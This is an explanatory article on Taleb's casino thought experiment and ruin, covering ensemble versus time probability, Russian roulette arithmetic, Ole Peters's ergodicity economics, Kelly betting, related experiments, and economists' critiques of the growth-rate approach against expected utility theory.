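# Taleb's casino thought experiment: ensemble probability, time probability and ruin

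## The casino example and the arithmetic of repeated ruin

In his casino thought experiment, Nassim Nicholas Taleb, an American essayist and former options trader, compares 100 people who each gamble at a casino once with one person who gambles there 100 days running. Somebody in the group may lose everything while the others carry on, but if the lone gambler loses everything, he cannot gamble on the remaining days. Taleb concludes that a probability measured across a group can mislead a person who faces the same risk repeatedly, and that people should ensure their survival before they weigh costs against benefits. The best-known version is in the last chapter of his book *Skin in the Game* (2018). Some of the argument's terms come from the physicists Ole Peters and Murray Gell-Mann. Critics dispute how much of the argument is new and whether it damages the standard theory of rational choice.

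### The two cases

Suppose that 100 people, picked at random, gamble at a casino and the 28th goes bust. This doesn't affect the 29th, so the combined results of all 100 give a fair estimate of the casino's edge, which is its average profit per unit bet. Repeating the exercise two or three times makes the estimate a good one, because by the law of large numbers the average of many independent results settles near the expected value, which is the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities.

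Now suppose that one person goes to the casino day after day, goes bust on day 28, and so cannot play on day 29. Taleb calls the chance of an outcome across the group *ensemble probability* and the chance for one person over repeated exposure *time probability*, and insists that they differ. He applies the point to the stock market, where no investor can count on the market's average return because none has unlimited money. Gene Callahan's review, *Getting Under Nassim Nicholas Taleb's Skin*, explains that sooner or later the investor loses enough to give up and leave the market.

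An ensemble average is taken over many people, or many possible histories, at one moment, while a time average is taken over one person's single history as it grows long. A quantity is *ergodic* if the two are equal. The review *'Skin in the Game' by Nassim Nicholas Taleb* (2020) gives the example of rolling two dice, which is ergodic because the average over all 36 possible results is 7, and so is the long-run average for one person who keeps rolling. Peters points out in *Menger 1934 revisited* (2011) that a probability distribution is enough to calculate an ensemble average, but a time average also needs a dynamic, a rule for how each period follows from the one before.

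In the casino, a gambler who goes bust stays bust. This makes bankruptcy an *absorbing barrier*, a state that a process can enter but not leave. *Ruin* means reaching such a barrier, whether it is bankruptcy, death or extinction. Ruin breaks ergodicity. Suppose 1% of solvent gamblers go bust each day, and a gambler scores 1 for each day he ends solvent and 0 for each day he does not. Across a large group, the average score at the end of the first day is 0.99. One gambler's average over time falls towards 0, because he eventually goes bust and scores 0 every day after that.

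### From the revolver to the casino

Taleb made this comparison long before he used the casino example. In *Fooled by Randomness* (2001), a bored tycoon offers $10 million to anyone who will play Russian roulette with one bullet in a six-chamber revolver. In the passage, which Farnam Street's *Nassim Taleb on the Notion of Alternative Histories* reproduces, Taleb counts six equally likely histories. The player becomes rich in five and dies in one. Taleb uses the example to discuss how people judge success. The public sees only the history that happened, and the winner may become a role model for his neighbours.

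Taleb then considers repeated play. He writes that a 25-year-old who plays once a year has a very slim chance of reaching 50, while thousands of such players would leave a handful of very rich survivors and a large cemetery. The chance of surviving 25 rounds is (5/6)²⁵, or about 1%, so about ten out of 1,000 players would live to collect $250 million each. Taleb mentions in the same book that he lost a comrade to Russian roulette during the Lebanese war, when they were in their teens.

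The idea of an absorbing barrier comes from trading, where a trader who goes bust can't trade his way back. Taleb says that his first book, *Dynamic Hedging*, was about how traders avoid that point, and that Peters and Gell-Mann later shed new light on it. He published an essay called "The Logic of Risk Taking", which the statistician William Briggs answered in a series of posts, *Taleb's Curious Views On Probability*. The closing chapter of *Skin in the Game* has the same title as the essay and again uses Russian roulette, this time for $1 million a pull. At a Talks at Google event, Taleb told listeners who disliked reading to read only that chapter, and he summed up its advice as "Take all the risks you want, but make sure you're there tomorrow." The Economist's *Black swan down* (2018) quoted the book's more formal version, "Rationality is avoidance of systemic ruin."

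### One day against a hundred days

The example doesn't specify odds, so we assume, as above, a hazard of 1% a day. The *hazard* is the chance of ruin in one period given survival until then. Of 100 people who play for one day, one goes bust on average. A person who plays for 100 days has a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, chance of surviving them all, and so a 63% chance of ruin. The chance that he goes bust by day 28 is already about 25%.

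The comparison of 1% with 63% changes both the number of people, from many to one, and the length of play, from one day to a hundred. If 100 people each play for 100 days, about 63 of them go bust, which matches the lone gambler's risk. A group therefore gives the right probability for an individual, provided its members play for as long as he does. The error is applying the one-day probability to a hundred days of play.

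The rates of ruin also agree if we count only the days people play. A gambler who plans to play for 100 days plays about 63 on average, because ruin cuts many runs short, and he has a 63% chance of ruin. That works out to one ruin per 100 days of play, the same as in the group.

Taleb's contrast still partly holds after this correction. The chance that at least one of the 100 one-day gamblers goes bust is also 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%, because both cases amount to running a 1% risk up to 100 times. But one group member's ruin doesn't affect the others, whereas a lone gambler's ruin ends all his remaining days of gambling. An individual could get the group's position by joining a pool of 100 gamblers who split all wins and losses every night, since each would bear a hundredth of anyone's loss. Similarly, *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (Peters and Gell-Mann, 2014) gives membership of a large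 resource-sharing group as one of the conditions under which an expected value is relevant to an individual.

Briggs sees nothing here beyond familiar probability. He writes that everybody knows a gambler who goes bust must stop and that other gamblers may still have money. He also doubts that people often use a group's model for a single gambler, or the reverse, at least with stocks, where so much money is involved. He is plainly right about the mathematics, since 1 − (1 − h)ⁿ is the textbook formula for the probability of ruin over n periods with a hazard h in each.

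His doubt about behaviour is weaker. Fansher, Walls and colleagues (2025), in *Narrative visualizations*, summarise earlier research as finding that people underestimate cumulative risks on average, although the average may combine many who underestimate severely with others who overestimate slightly. People also find the cumulative figure implausible and start to distrust the data behind it. These findings concern risks such as sun exposure and driving without a seat belt, so they don't settle what professional investors do, but they do suggest that people don't apply the textbook formula intuitively.

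It's also easy to overestimate the risk of ruin by adding up the individual risks. That would give the lone gambler a 100% chance of ruin by day 100. The teaching material that Fansher and colleagues showed people just before Thanksgiving 2020 put the COVID risk at a dinner for ten at 40%, which is ten times the assumed infection rate of 4%. If the guests' infections are independent, the chance that at least one has the virus is about 34%.

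Taleb's remedy is to assume that the exposure repeats as often as the person will really take it, and to calculate how much life expectancy it removes. One motorcycle ride removes almost none, but a habit of riding removes a noticeable amount, and he reckons that someone who also smokes, flies his own propeller plane and joins the mafia is nearly certain to die early. If the casino example's 1% hazard is a risk of death, a person with 40 years left loses about five months of life expectancy by taking it once. If he takes it every day, his life expectancy falls to 100 days.

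Some small risks stay small even when repeated over a lifetime. Taleb puts the risk of being killed as a pedestrian at one per 47,000 years. For someone who would otherwise live to 80, that is a lifetime risk of roughly 0.17%, or an average loss of about 25 days of life. He calls this close to zero in an interview that Arnold Kling excerpted in *This is Nassim Taleb Week*, and adds that the answer would change for humanity as a whole. Briggs objects to the figure. He argues that a probability depends on what one takes as given, so a national average is a poor guide for somebody who can see a bus coming at the crossing. That is a fair objection to any fixed hazard, including the casino's 1%, and much depends on whether the hazard stays fixed.

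### When ruin becomes certain

Taleb often claims that repeated exposure makes ruin certain. In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014), he and his co-authors write that someone who keeps repeating a tiny risk of ruin will "eventually go bust with probability 1", and that we must therefore treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if it were inevitable. The first claim is mathematically correct if the hazard is constant. With their figure of one in ten thousand per exposure, the chance of ruin is 1% after 100 exposures, 63% after 10,000 and over 99% after 50,000.

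But hazards can fall. Let h₁, h₂, h₃ and so on be the hazards in successive periods, all below 1. The chance of surviving n periods is the product

(1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − hₙ).

Each factor 1 − h is at most e^(−h), so the product is at most e^(−(h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ)). If the hazards add up to infinity, the chance of survival goes to zero. If their sum is finite, the chance of survival levels off above zero, so the person may never be ruined. For example, a gambler whose hazard starts at 1% and halves every day has a just under 2% chance of ever being ruined.

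Even when the hazards add up to infinity, ruin can take a very long time. If the daily hazard is 1%, then a half of 1%, then a third of 1%, and so on, the sum is infinite and ruin is certain, but the probability of ruin within the first million days (about 2,700 years) is only 13%. Taleb's Lindy effect is similar. It says that a Broadway show that has run for 100 days will run for another 100 on average. If the expected remaining run always equals the run so far, the hazard at age t is 2/t, so every show eventually closes, but an older show is much less likely to close on any given night.

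Casino games favour the house, so repeated betting is as bad as Taleb says. The philosopher John Norton, in *Paradoxes From Probability Theory*, takes a player who has $50 and bets $1 at a time on red at American roulette, where red comes up 18 times in 38. The player stops when he has doubled his money or lost it all. His probability of losing it all is 0.9949. If he bets the whole $50 on a single spin instead, it is 20/38, or about 53%. Betting $1 at a time is riskier because he makes around 950 bets on average, and the house keeps an average of 5% of each.

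Shift the odds slightly in the player's favour and certainty disappears. Say that he wins each even-money bet of one unit with probability 0.51. Let r be the probability that a player with a single unit is ever ruined. He loses the first bet with probability 0.49 and is finished. Otherwise he has two units, and to be ruined from there his fortune has to fall by one unit and then by one more, which has probability r². So

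r = 0.49 + 0.51r².

The solutions are 1 and 0.49/0.51, and the smaller one is correct for a favourable game. A player with 50 units must fall by one unit 50 times, so his chance of ever being ruined is (0.49/0.51)⁵⁰, or about 13.5%. He gains 0.02 units per bet on average, and as his winnings grow, the hazard shrinks fast enough for the sum of the hazards to stay finite. Halving the size of his bets gives him 100 units, which lowers his chance of ruin to below 2%. Norton concludes that many small bets are the worst way to play an unfavourable game and the best way to play a favourable one.

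Taleb accepts that group odds can carry over to an individual whose stakes are compatible with the Kelly criterion, the rule of staking the fraction of wealth that maximises its long-run growth. He also cites the actuary Harald Cramér for the view that insurance works only where no single shock can bring ruin. The player with 50 units meets that condition, because it takes a long run of losses to ruin him. In Russian roulette, a single shot can kill the player, whatever reserves he has built up.

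### Costs and benefits in Russian roulette

Taleb also concludes that "the presence of ruin does not allow cost-benefit analyses", a claim Briggs quotes and rejects. Kling, in *Playing the Game of Life to Avoid Losing*, quotes a related passage in which Taleb calls irrational anything that hinders the survival of a person, a tribe or something larger.

*Skin in the Game* uses Russian roulette as an example. If 100 people each play once for $1 million, the expected payoff is $833,333 per person. Callahan explains that we can't multiply this by 100 and promise $83 million to one person who plays 100 times, because he will almost certainly die before the last round and miss the remaining payoffs.

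That is true, but the error is in the multiplication, which counts the hundredth round even if the player has already died. The alternative is to evaluate the whole plan from the start. A player who plans n rounds survives them all with probability (5/6)ⁿ and then has n million dollars. If winnings are worthless to a dead player, his expected gain is n(5/6)ⁿ million dollars.

| Rounds planned | Chance of surviving them all | Expected gain |
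|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | $833,000 |
| 3 | 58% | $1.74 million |
| 5 | 40% | $2.01 million |
| 6 | 33% | $2.01 million |
| 10 | 16% | $1.62 million |
| 25 | 1% | $262,000 |
| 50 | 0.01% | $5,500 |
| 100 | 1 in 83 million | $1.21 |

The expected gain peaks at five and six rounds, which give exactly the same value, and then falls towards zero. A player who is already k million dollars up stakes all of it on the next pull to win one million more. The pull raises his expected gain only if (5/6)(k + 1) is greater than k, that is, while k is below 5. Anyone who calculates this way will turn down the 100-round plan without any special rule about ruin. Briggs is right at least that the possibility of ruin doesn't by itself make the method fail.

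Still, few people would want to follow the table's best plan, which carries a 60% chance of death. It ranks best because the calculation counts the money that a dead player forfeits but not the loss of his life. If his heirs could keep the winnings, the expected gain would rise with every extra round, towards $5 million, so there would be no point at which to stop. But if dying counts as a loss of more than $5 million, even one round isn't worth playing. The decision therefore depends heavily on the dollar value assigned to death, and Taleb in effect refuses to assign one.

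Another problem with the averages in the table is that hardly anybody gets them. If 1,000 people each play 25 rounds, about 990 die and ten leave with $25 million each. The mean gain is $262,000, but none of the thousand gets close to that amount. Death makes the split extreme here, but the average is similarly lopsided in Peters's best-known example, a repeated coin toss in which no player ever loses everything.

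## How Ole Peters's ergodicity economics treats repeated gambles

Peters and Gell-Mann, whom Taleb credits, analyse the coin toss in *Evaluating gambles using dynamics*. The players lose money because of how gains and losses compound. Peters has since developed the idea into a research programme, ergodicity economics, which models people as choosing whatever makes their wealth grow fastest over time. He and Alexander Adamou, a colleague at the London Mathematical Laboratory, published a textbook on it in 2025.

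### The coin toss

A player tosses a fair coin every round. Heads raises his wealth by 50% and tails lowers it by 40%. If he starts with $100, he has $150 or $60 after one round, which is $105 on average, so the gamble looks favourable.

After two rounds the four equally likely results are $225, $90, $90 and $36. The mean has risen to $110.25, but three of the four results are losses. One head and one tail, in either order, multiply his wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. Over a long run heads and tails come up about equally often, so a typical player loses 10% every two rounds, or about 5.1% a round (√0.9 ≈ 0.949).

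After 100 rounds, mean wealth is 1.05¹⁰⁰, or about 131 times the starting wealth, while the median is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005 times. For a player who starts with $100, the mean is over $13,000 and the median is 52 cents. He needs at least 56 heads to come out ahead, which has a 14% chance of happening, and only about 1% of players finish above the mean. More than half of the mean comes from players who toss at least 71 heads, and only one player in 62,000 does that. A group of 1,000 probably won't include anyone so lucky, so the group's average will usually be well below 131 times the starting wealth.

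Peters and Gell-Mann use the example to correct a textbook by Chernoff and Moses, which advises repeating any game with a favourable expected value because the player's money is bound to increase eventually. That advice is sound if the stakes are fixed sums. Suppose the player wins $50 or loses $40 every round, however much he has. His expected gain is $5 a round, and his own average gain per round also approaches $5 as he keeps playing, provided he can borrow when he runs out of money. Peters and Gell-Mann call this additive repetition, and the original game, where the stakes are proportions of wealth, multiplicative repetition.

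### Why the logarithm of wealth is useful

In the multiplicative game, a winning toss pays $50 to a player with $100 and $5,000 to a player with $10,000. The stakes in dollars change as a player wins and loses, so his average dollar gain over time doesn't settle at the expected value.

Logarithms remove this problem because they turn multiplication into addition. Heads adds ln 1.5, or about 0.405, to the logarithm of a player's wealth, and tails adds ln 0.6, or about −0.511, however rich he is. Every round is an independent draw from the same two numbers. The law of large numbers therefore applies to one player's many rounds just as it does to many players' single rounds, and both averages are

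(0.405 − 0.511)/2 ≈ −0.053.

This is the growth rate, the average change per round in the logarithm of wealth. Converting it back gives e^(−0.053) ≈ 0.949, which is the typical player's 5.1% loss per round. The change per round in the logarithm of wealth is ergodic, although the logarithm isn't, because it drifts downwards.

Peters's rule is to choose the option with the highest growth rate. A player who follows it turns down the coin toss, because its growth rate is below zero, the rate for keeping his money. In the additive game, he compares average dollar gains instead and accepts the bet.

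### From wealth dynamics to utility functions

Economists could already explain why someone might refuse the coin toss. A utility function measures how much each level of wealth is worth to a person, and under expected utility theory, a rational person chooses the option with the highest probability-weighted utility. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli proposed a logarithmic function, reasoning that an extra dollar matters less to someone who already has many. A person with that function refuses the coin toss because the calculation is the same as Peters's.

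Economists usually treat the utility function as a description of a person's tastes, whereas Peters derives it from the person's circumstances. In *The ergodicity problem in economics* (2019), he points out that the same growth-maximising person would look brave in an additive gamble and scared in a multiplicative one.

Peters and Adamou (2026), in *The time interpretation of expected utility theory*, extend this beyond the two cases. Let b(x) be the size of the random fluctuations that a person with wealth x faces. They look for a utility function whose slope at x is proportional to 1/b(x), so that a typical fluctuation changes utility by the same amount whatever the person's wealth. If the fluctuations are the same size at every level of wealth, the function is a straight line. If they are proportional to wealth, it is the logarithm, and if they are proportional to the square root of wealth,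 it is the square root, which Gabriel Cramer had proposed in 1728. They also construct a case in which fluctuations shrink as wealth grows, where seeking risk is the best policy because a person who gets rich tends to stay rich.

Not every wealth process has a matching utility function. The average change in wealth, a(x), must also satisfy

a(x) = b(x)(k + b′(x)/2)

for some constant k. Consider someone who has investments and also earns a fixed salary. His fluctuations are proportional to his wealth, so the right-hand side is too, which leaves no room for the salary. Peters and Adamou suggest additive dynamics for a worker without savings and multiplicative dynamics for someone with a lot of invested capital, but many people have both a job and savings, and the exact match fails for them.

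### The Kelly stake

So far the player has had to risk all his wealth on every toss. If he can choose what fraction f to stake, heads multiplies his wealth by 1 + 0.5f and tails by 1 − 0.4f. His growth rate is

g(f) = ½ ln(1 + 0.5f) + ½ ln(1 − 0.4f).

Setting the derivative to zero gives 0.5/(1 + 0.5f) = 0.4/(1 − 0.4f), so f = 0.25. This is the Kelly stake, named after John Kelly, who published the method in 1956.

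| Fraction staked | Growth of the mean per round | Growth for a typical player per round | Median after 100 rounds (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 1.49 |
| 25% | 1.25% | 0.6% | 1.86 |
| 50% | 2.5% | 0% | 1.00 |
| 75% | 3.75% | −1.9% | 0.15 |
| 100% | 5% | −5.1% | 0.005 |

The mean keeps rising with the stake, but a typical player does best at 25% and loses money above 50%. The coin toss is therefore a good gamble if the stake is small enough. Peters acknowledges that gamblers have long known this, and he says his own contribution, which is to frame it as a question of ergodicity, is modest.

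Some evidence suggests that people bet roughly this way without being told to. *Ergodicity transformations predict human decision-making under risk* (Skjold, Steinkamp and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Haghani and Dewey let people bet repeatedly on a coin for which the Kelly stake was 20%. People staked about 15% on average, but stakes varied a lot between people and from one bet to the next.

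### Pooling and insurance

Players who must stake everything can still improve their growth by sharing. Suppose two players toss separate coins and split their combined wealth equally after every round. Each player's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 if both toss heads, by 1.05 if they toss one of each, and by 0.6 if both toss tails. The growth rate is

¼ ln 1.5 + ½ ln 1.05 + ¼ ln 0.6 ≈ −0.002,

so they lose about 0.2% a round instead of 5.1%. Three players who share in the same way gain about 1.6% a round, and ten gain about 4%. As the group grows, each member's growth approaches the 5% of the mean. The tosses have to be independent, though. If everybody bets on the same coin, they all win or lose together and sharing changes nothing.

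Insurance works in a similar way. If people cared only about expected value, a buyer would pay at most his expected loss and a seller would charge at least that much, so neither could gain from a contract. Wand, Kamps and Skjold (2024), in *Cooperation in a non-Ergodic World on a Network*, calculate the fees that people would accept if they maximised growth instead. In their formulas, a player with $100 who faces one coin toss would pay up to $5.13 to be rid of it, and another player with $100 would take it over for $4.66 or more. Any fee in between raises both growth rates. Somebody with $1,000 would pay up to $3.99 to take over the toss, because the bet is favourable and small relative to his wealth. People with logarithmic utility would agree to the same fees, so the existence of insurance doesn't favour Peters's theory over Bernoulli's.

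Wand and colleagues also simulated 4,096 agents on a grid, where each agent could make insurance contracts only with its four neighbours. All of them did better than they would have without insurance, but lasting clusters of rich and poor agents formed.

### Ruin and the logarithm of zero

Unlike the casino gambler, a player in the coin toss never reaches zero, because losing 40% always leaves him 60% (ignoring rounding to whole cents). A player with 52 cents left can still play on and could in principle recover. His losses come from compounding rather than from an absorbing barrier, so the two examples show different ways in which a group's average can be a poor guide for an individual.

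The additive game has a ruin barrier if players can't borrow. Suppose a player starts with $100, wins $50 or loses $40 each round, and must stop when his money runs out. He has a better than even chance of eventually going bust, even though his expected gain is $5 in every round he plays. The additive rule doesn't account for this risk because it assumes he can go into debt and keep playing.

The multiplicative case has the opposite difficulty. The logarithm of wealth falls without limit as wealth approaches zero, so any chance of losing everything makes the expected logarithm minus infinity, whether that chance is 50% or one in a billion. A day at the casino therefore gets the same score as a hundred days. Someone following the growth rule would refuse both, consistent with Taleb's refusal to trade ruin against benefits. But if every available option carries some risk of ruin, as it usually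 does when ruin includes death, the rule can't identify the safest one.

Peters and Adamou's more formal version doesn't solve this problem. They say to choose the process whose probability of being ahead approaches 1 over time. If one option carries a single 1% risk of ruin and another a single 50% risk, even the safer option's probability of being ahead can't exceed 99%, so the criterion doesn't select either.

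Peters and Gell-Mann call zero wealth "a special state" but don't develop the point. They also set aside a bet after which the player drops dead, because they didn't design their methods for such cases. Abramowitz's *Capital Games and Growth Equilibria* (2025) has a similar limit. It derives players' utilities in games from their payoffs, using the axiom from Peters and Adamou's textbook that people maximise the time-average growth rate of their capital. For multiplicative dynamics, the method requires every player's starting capital and every possible payoff to be above zero, which rules out a game that could bankrupt someone.

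The growth rule can still help a player avoid ruin when he chooses the stake. A Kelly bettor never puts all his wealth on a bet that can lose the whole stake. The rule can't help him compare risks of ruin he can't avoid.

Gambles that only come close to ruin can also produce strange results. Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*, imagine a person with $10,000 who must choose between two processes lasting three rounds. The first divides his wealth by 1,000 every round, so he is certain to end up with almost nothing. The second has a 99.99% chance each round of multiplying his wealth by ten, and otherwise divides it by 10^200,000. Almost anyone would choose the second, which gives him a better than 99.9% chance of finishing with $10 million. Yet its growth rate, in base-10 logarithms, is about −19 a round, compared with −3 for the first, so ranking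 by growth rate favors the first. That ranking makes sense over many thousands of rounds, because the disaster would eventually happen and outweigh all the gains, but it is terrible advice over three.

### Experiments with additive and multiplicative gambles

If Peters is right, people should become more cautious when a gamble changes from additive to multiplicative. Meder, Rabe and colleagues (2021) tested this in Copenhagen in *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans*. They recruited 20 people but excluded one who fell asleep and another who failed to learn the task. The remaining 18 took part on two days, starting each with 1,000 Danish kroner (about $155). They first watched a series of images change their wealth and learned what each image did. On one day the images added or subtracted fixed sums, and on the other they multiplied wealth by fixed factors, from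 roughly a half to roughly two.

The participants then made 312 choices a day between pairs of 50–50 gambles on these images, without seeing the results. At the end of each day, the researchers picked ten of each participant's chosen gambles at random and applied them to that participant's money.

The researchers used the choices to estimate each person's risk aversion on a scale where 0 corresponds to linear utility and 1 to logarithmic utility. Peters's theory predicts 0 on the additive day and 1 on the multiplicative day. The most likely values were 0.15 and 1.15. Every participant was more risk averse on the multiplicative day, by an average of 1.001.

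The raw choices fit the theory less clearly. Linear and logarithmic utility led to different predictions in only 25 of the 312 choices. On the multiplicative day, participants took the logarithmic option in 72% of these, as predicted. On the additive day they took it in 49%, although the theory predicts that they would favour the linear one.

Doctor and colleagues, responding to an early version of the study, object that Meder and colleagues analysed each round as if it were the only choice and its result were paid out immediately. Participants received only the final payout, so a test of expected utility theory should apply the utility function to that. One fixed utility function could then produce a pattern similar to the one the study found. Suppose someone with logarithmic utility has 1,000 kroner and expects to finish with 5,000. In an additive game, a loss of 400 kroner is 40% of his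 current wealth but only about 8% of his expected final wealth, so he will look less cautious than a round-by-round analysis predicts. In a multiplicative game, losing 40% now still means 40% less at the end, so he will look as cautious as that analysis predicts. Doctor and colleagues add that compounding is harder to assess and that people tend to avoid odds they are unsure of, which could also explain the extra caution in the multiplicative game.

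Meder and colleagues reply that participants could hardly have worked out their expected wealth from hundreds of hidden results. That is plausible, but someone can roughly expect to finish richer without the full calculation.

A second group, at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, got a more mixed result. *The influence of ergodicity on risk affinity of timed and non-timed respondents* (Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues, 2022) compared people who had to choose quickly with people who didn't. According to Skjold and colleagues, participants were more cautious with multiplicative gambles only under time pressure.

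Skjold and colleagues, including Peters and Oliver Hulme, a senior member of the original Copenhagen team, published a larger replication in July 2026. They registered their analysis in advance and kept 58 of the 68 people they recruited. Participants made 160 choices in each of two sessions. They could always see their wealth, which was updated after every choice, and their payout was proportional to their final wealth. All 58 were more cautious in the multiplicative session, and the group estimates, 0.10 and 1.06, were even closer to the predicted 0 and 1. Personality still mattered, since people who were relatively cautious in one session tended to be relatively cautious in the other.

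The replication makes it unlikely that a small sample or hidden wealth produced the original result. The main objection still applies, because Skjold and colleagues also model each choice separately, using the person's wealth at that moment. Neither Copenhagen experiment tests how people respond to ruin. Participants couldn't lose their own money, and Skjold and colleagues excluded from their analysis any choice that could have taken a participant's wealth below zero, because their model can't handle negative wealth.

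## Whether the argument refutes expected utility theory

Peters also makes the bolder claim, which Taleb endorses, that economists mistake an average over many possible outcomes for what will happen to one person over time. In 2019 Peters accused expected utility theory and its descendants of "an indiscriminate assumption of ergodicity". He argues that an expected value is an average over imagined worlds, and a person lives in only one of them. In his view, the average matters to that person only if they can share results with other people, or if it equals their own average over time.

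The argument is a good objection to maximising expected money. Someone who does that will stake everything on Peters's coin toss every round and will almost certainly end up poor. But expected utility theory doesn't require maximising expected money. It allows many utility functions, including the logarithmic one, which gives the same choices as Peters's growth rule on multiplicative gambles.

In *The Peters Paradox*, the economist Farmer argues that the contrast between the rising mean and the falling typical path has "nothing to do with ergodicity". It follows from Jensen's inequality, by which the average of the logarithms of varying amounts is less than the logarithm of their average. For one toss, the average logarithm of the multiplier is −0.053, while the logarithm of the average multiplier, 1.05, is +0.049. The inequality explains why these numbers differ, but not why the lower one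 should matter to a single player. Peters's point is that it matters because the player's own average logarithm over many tosses approaches it. All of this is still consistent with expected utility theory if the player has logarithmic utility.

Peters and Adamou go further and write that "expected utility maximisers don't maximise utility". Their example is a player whose utility equals his wealth, so he accepts the coin toss and almost certainly loses utility as he keeps playing. The example is correct, but the player wouldn't necessarily regret playing. He values every dollar equally, which hardly anyone does, so for him a tiny chance of an enormous fortune makes up for the likely loss.

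### What the axioms assume

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern put expected utility theory on a new footing in the 1940s. They started from axioms about how a person ranks probability distributions over outcomes:

- He can compare any two distributions, and his preferences don't go round in circles.
- If he prefers A to B and B to C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good to him as B (continuity).
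- If he prefers A to B, he also prefers a 50% chance of A to a 50% chance of B when the other 50% is the same in both cases, and likewise for other percentages (independence).

Anyone who satisfies these axioms chooses as if he gave each outcome a utility and maximised the average utility. We infer the utilities from his choices. Suppose he has $100 and can toss a biased coin that leaves him with $150 on heads or $60 on tails. If he is indifferent when the chance of heads is 56%, we can set the utility of $60 at 0 and of $150 at 1, which gives $100 a utility of 0.56. Logarithmic utility gives almost exactly this figure, while someone who cared only about expected money would be indifferent at 44%. He makes each choice once, and the method doesn't involve other people or the long run.

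Doctor and colleagues make this their main reply. Peters objected that he can't collect the average results of "my multiverse clones". They answer that nobody has to receive the expected utility, and that there may be no outcome with that utility. In their view, only Peters's theory needs an assumption about ergodicity, because he uses that assumption to equate a time average with an expected value. Their reply answers the objection as Peters worded it.

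Rao argues in *Are economists getting choice theory all wrong because of ergodicity?* that the complaint about imaginary worlds applies to Peters's own growth rule. In Rao's example, a friend offers a bet on an evenly matched cricket game between India and England, with the same stakes as the coin toss. The game happens only once, so to apply the growth rule, a person has to imagine replaying it forever, with only his wealth carrying over from one replay to the next. Rao finds this stranger than imagining the game's two possible results.

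Rao also doubts that the growth rule can distinguish one toss from a package of two, although the number of tosses may matter a lot. Someone with $100 who urgently needs $200 gains nothing from one toss, which leaves him with at most $150, but two tosses give him a 25% chance of reaching his target.

Even so, expected utility theory does not describe people's choices well. Rao agrees with Doctor and colleagues, and with the economist Ben Golub, who responded to Peters on Twitter, that the theory has many known problems. The most famous is the Allais paradox. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet they also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. The second decision only removes an 89% chance of $1 million from both options in the first, so no utility function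 fits both preferences.

Doctor and colleagues say that many economists already use alternatives such as prospect theory for this reason. Peters's theory doesn't solve the paradox, because if the dynamics are the same in both decisions, the growth rule is itself an expected utility rule and makes the same wrong prediction.

### The three-round counterexample

Doctor and colleagues also argue that growth is the wrong thing to maximise. In their three-round example, the growth rule picks process A, which is certain to reduce $10,000 to almost nothing, over process B, which almost always turns it into $10 million.

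Logarithmic utility also picks A, so the example counts equally against Bernoulli's function. But expected utility theory allows other utility functions, and square-root utility picks B, which scores about 3,161 to A's 0.003. B's disaster has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each round, so most people who choose B avoid it unless the game lasts about 7,000 rounds or more. Only then does A have a better than even chance of finishing ahead. Peters's rule ranks both processes by how they perform over infinitely many rounds, so it gives the same answer for three rounds as for a million.

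### Toda's portfolio test

Toda (2024), in *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience*, compares the two theories on an investment problem. An investor keeps a fraction θ of his wealth in a risky asset with expected return μ and volatility σ, and the rest in a safe asset that returns r. His long-run growth rate is

r + (μ − r)θ − σ²θ²/2,

where the last term is the cost of volatility. Growth is highest at θ = (μ − r)/σ². In expected utility theory, with the most commonly used family of utility functions, the best fraction is θ = (μ − r)/(γσ²). Here γ measures the investor's risk aversion, and γ = 1 is logarithmic utility.

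Toda gives no figures, but Peters's earlier paper *Optimal leverage from non-ergodicity* (2009) uses an example excess return μ − r of 5% and a volatility of 18%. The growth-maximising fraction is then 0.05/0.18², or about 1.54, so the investor should borrow 54% of his wealth to buy the risky asset. Someone with γ = 2 would invest 77% of his wealth in it, and someone with γ = 4 only 39%.

Toda calls Peters's programme unfalsifiable because it has produced few testable predictions, but concedes that this formula is one. The formula is more precise than the one from expected utility theory, since nobody can observe γ directly. In *Leverage efficiency*, Peters and Adamou (2011) also predict that market prices tend to adjust until the best fraction is 1 and borrowing to buy more of the market no longer helps. With 18% volatility, that requires an excess return of about 3.2%. The Copenhagen experiments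 tested a further prediction, so "unfalsifiable" is too strong.

Toda's other example is harder for Peters to answer. A person lives through youth, middle age and retirement, and decides in each period how much to spend and how to invest the rest. Toda says that any first-year doctoral student in economics could formulate this problem, but doubts that ergodicity economics has an answer. A person who followed the growth rule literally would spend nothing, because spending reduces wealth. Doctor and colleagues also object that people care about their spending along the way, and may want to spend more while they are raising children.

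Rao suggests testing the theory on fisheries, where economists have good data on catches and fish stocks. They could check whether a utility function derived from the growth of the stock predicts fishing better than the usual assumption that fishers maximise profit.

### How Peters and his colleagues responded

*Nature Physics* published Doctor and colleagues' letter in 2020 alongside Peters's response, *Reply to: Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*. A longer exchange followed in 2023. Ford and Kay, in *The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decisionmaking Under Uncertainty*, argued that Peters misunderstands utility theory and that no general theory of risky choice can leave out psychology. They also thought his method works only where no measurable uncertainty remains. Hulme, Vanhoyweghen and colleagues (2023), including Peters, replied that uncertainty is large where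 their model operates.

Both sides can have a point because, as the coin toss is repeated, a player's average growth rate becomes nearly certain while his wealth becomes less predictable. The standard deviation of his average growth rate is 0.046 after 100 tosses and 0.0046 after 10,000. One standard deviation of luck multiplies or divides his wealth by about 98 after 100 tosses, and by about 10²⁰ after 10,000. Whether he faces much risk therefore depends on whether he cares about his growth rate or his wealth. This supports Ford and Kay's point about psychology, and Rao also counts caring about growth as a psychological assumption.

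In their latest paper, Peters and Adamou defend their theory as an explanation of risk attitudes. They cite a 2017 review by Friedman, Isaac, James and Sunder, which found that utility functions estimated from people's choices in one setting predict poorly in others. If a person's circumstances determine his utility function, researchers can work it out before he chooses, and it should change when his circumstances do. The Copenhagen results are encouraging here, but the objections to their round-by-round analysis remain.

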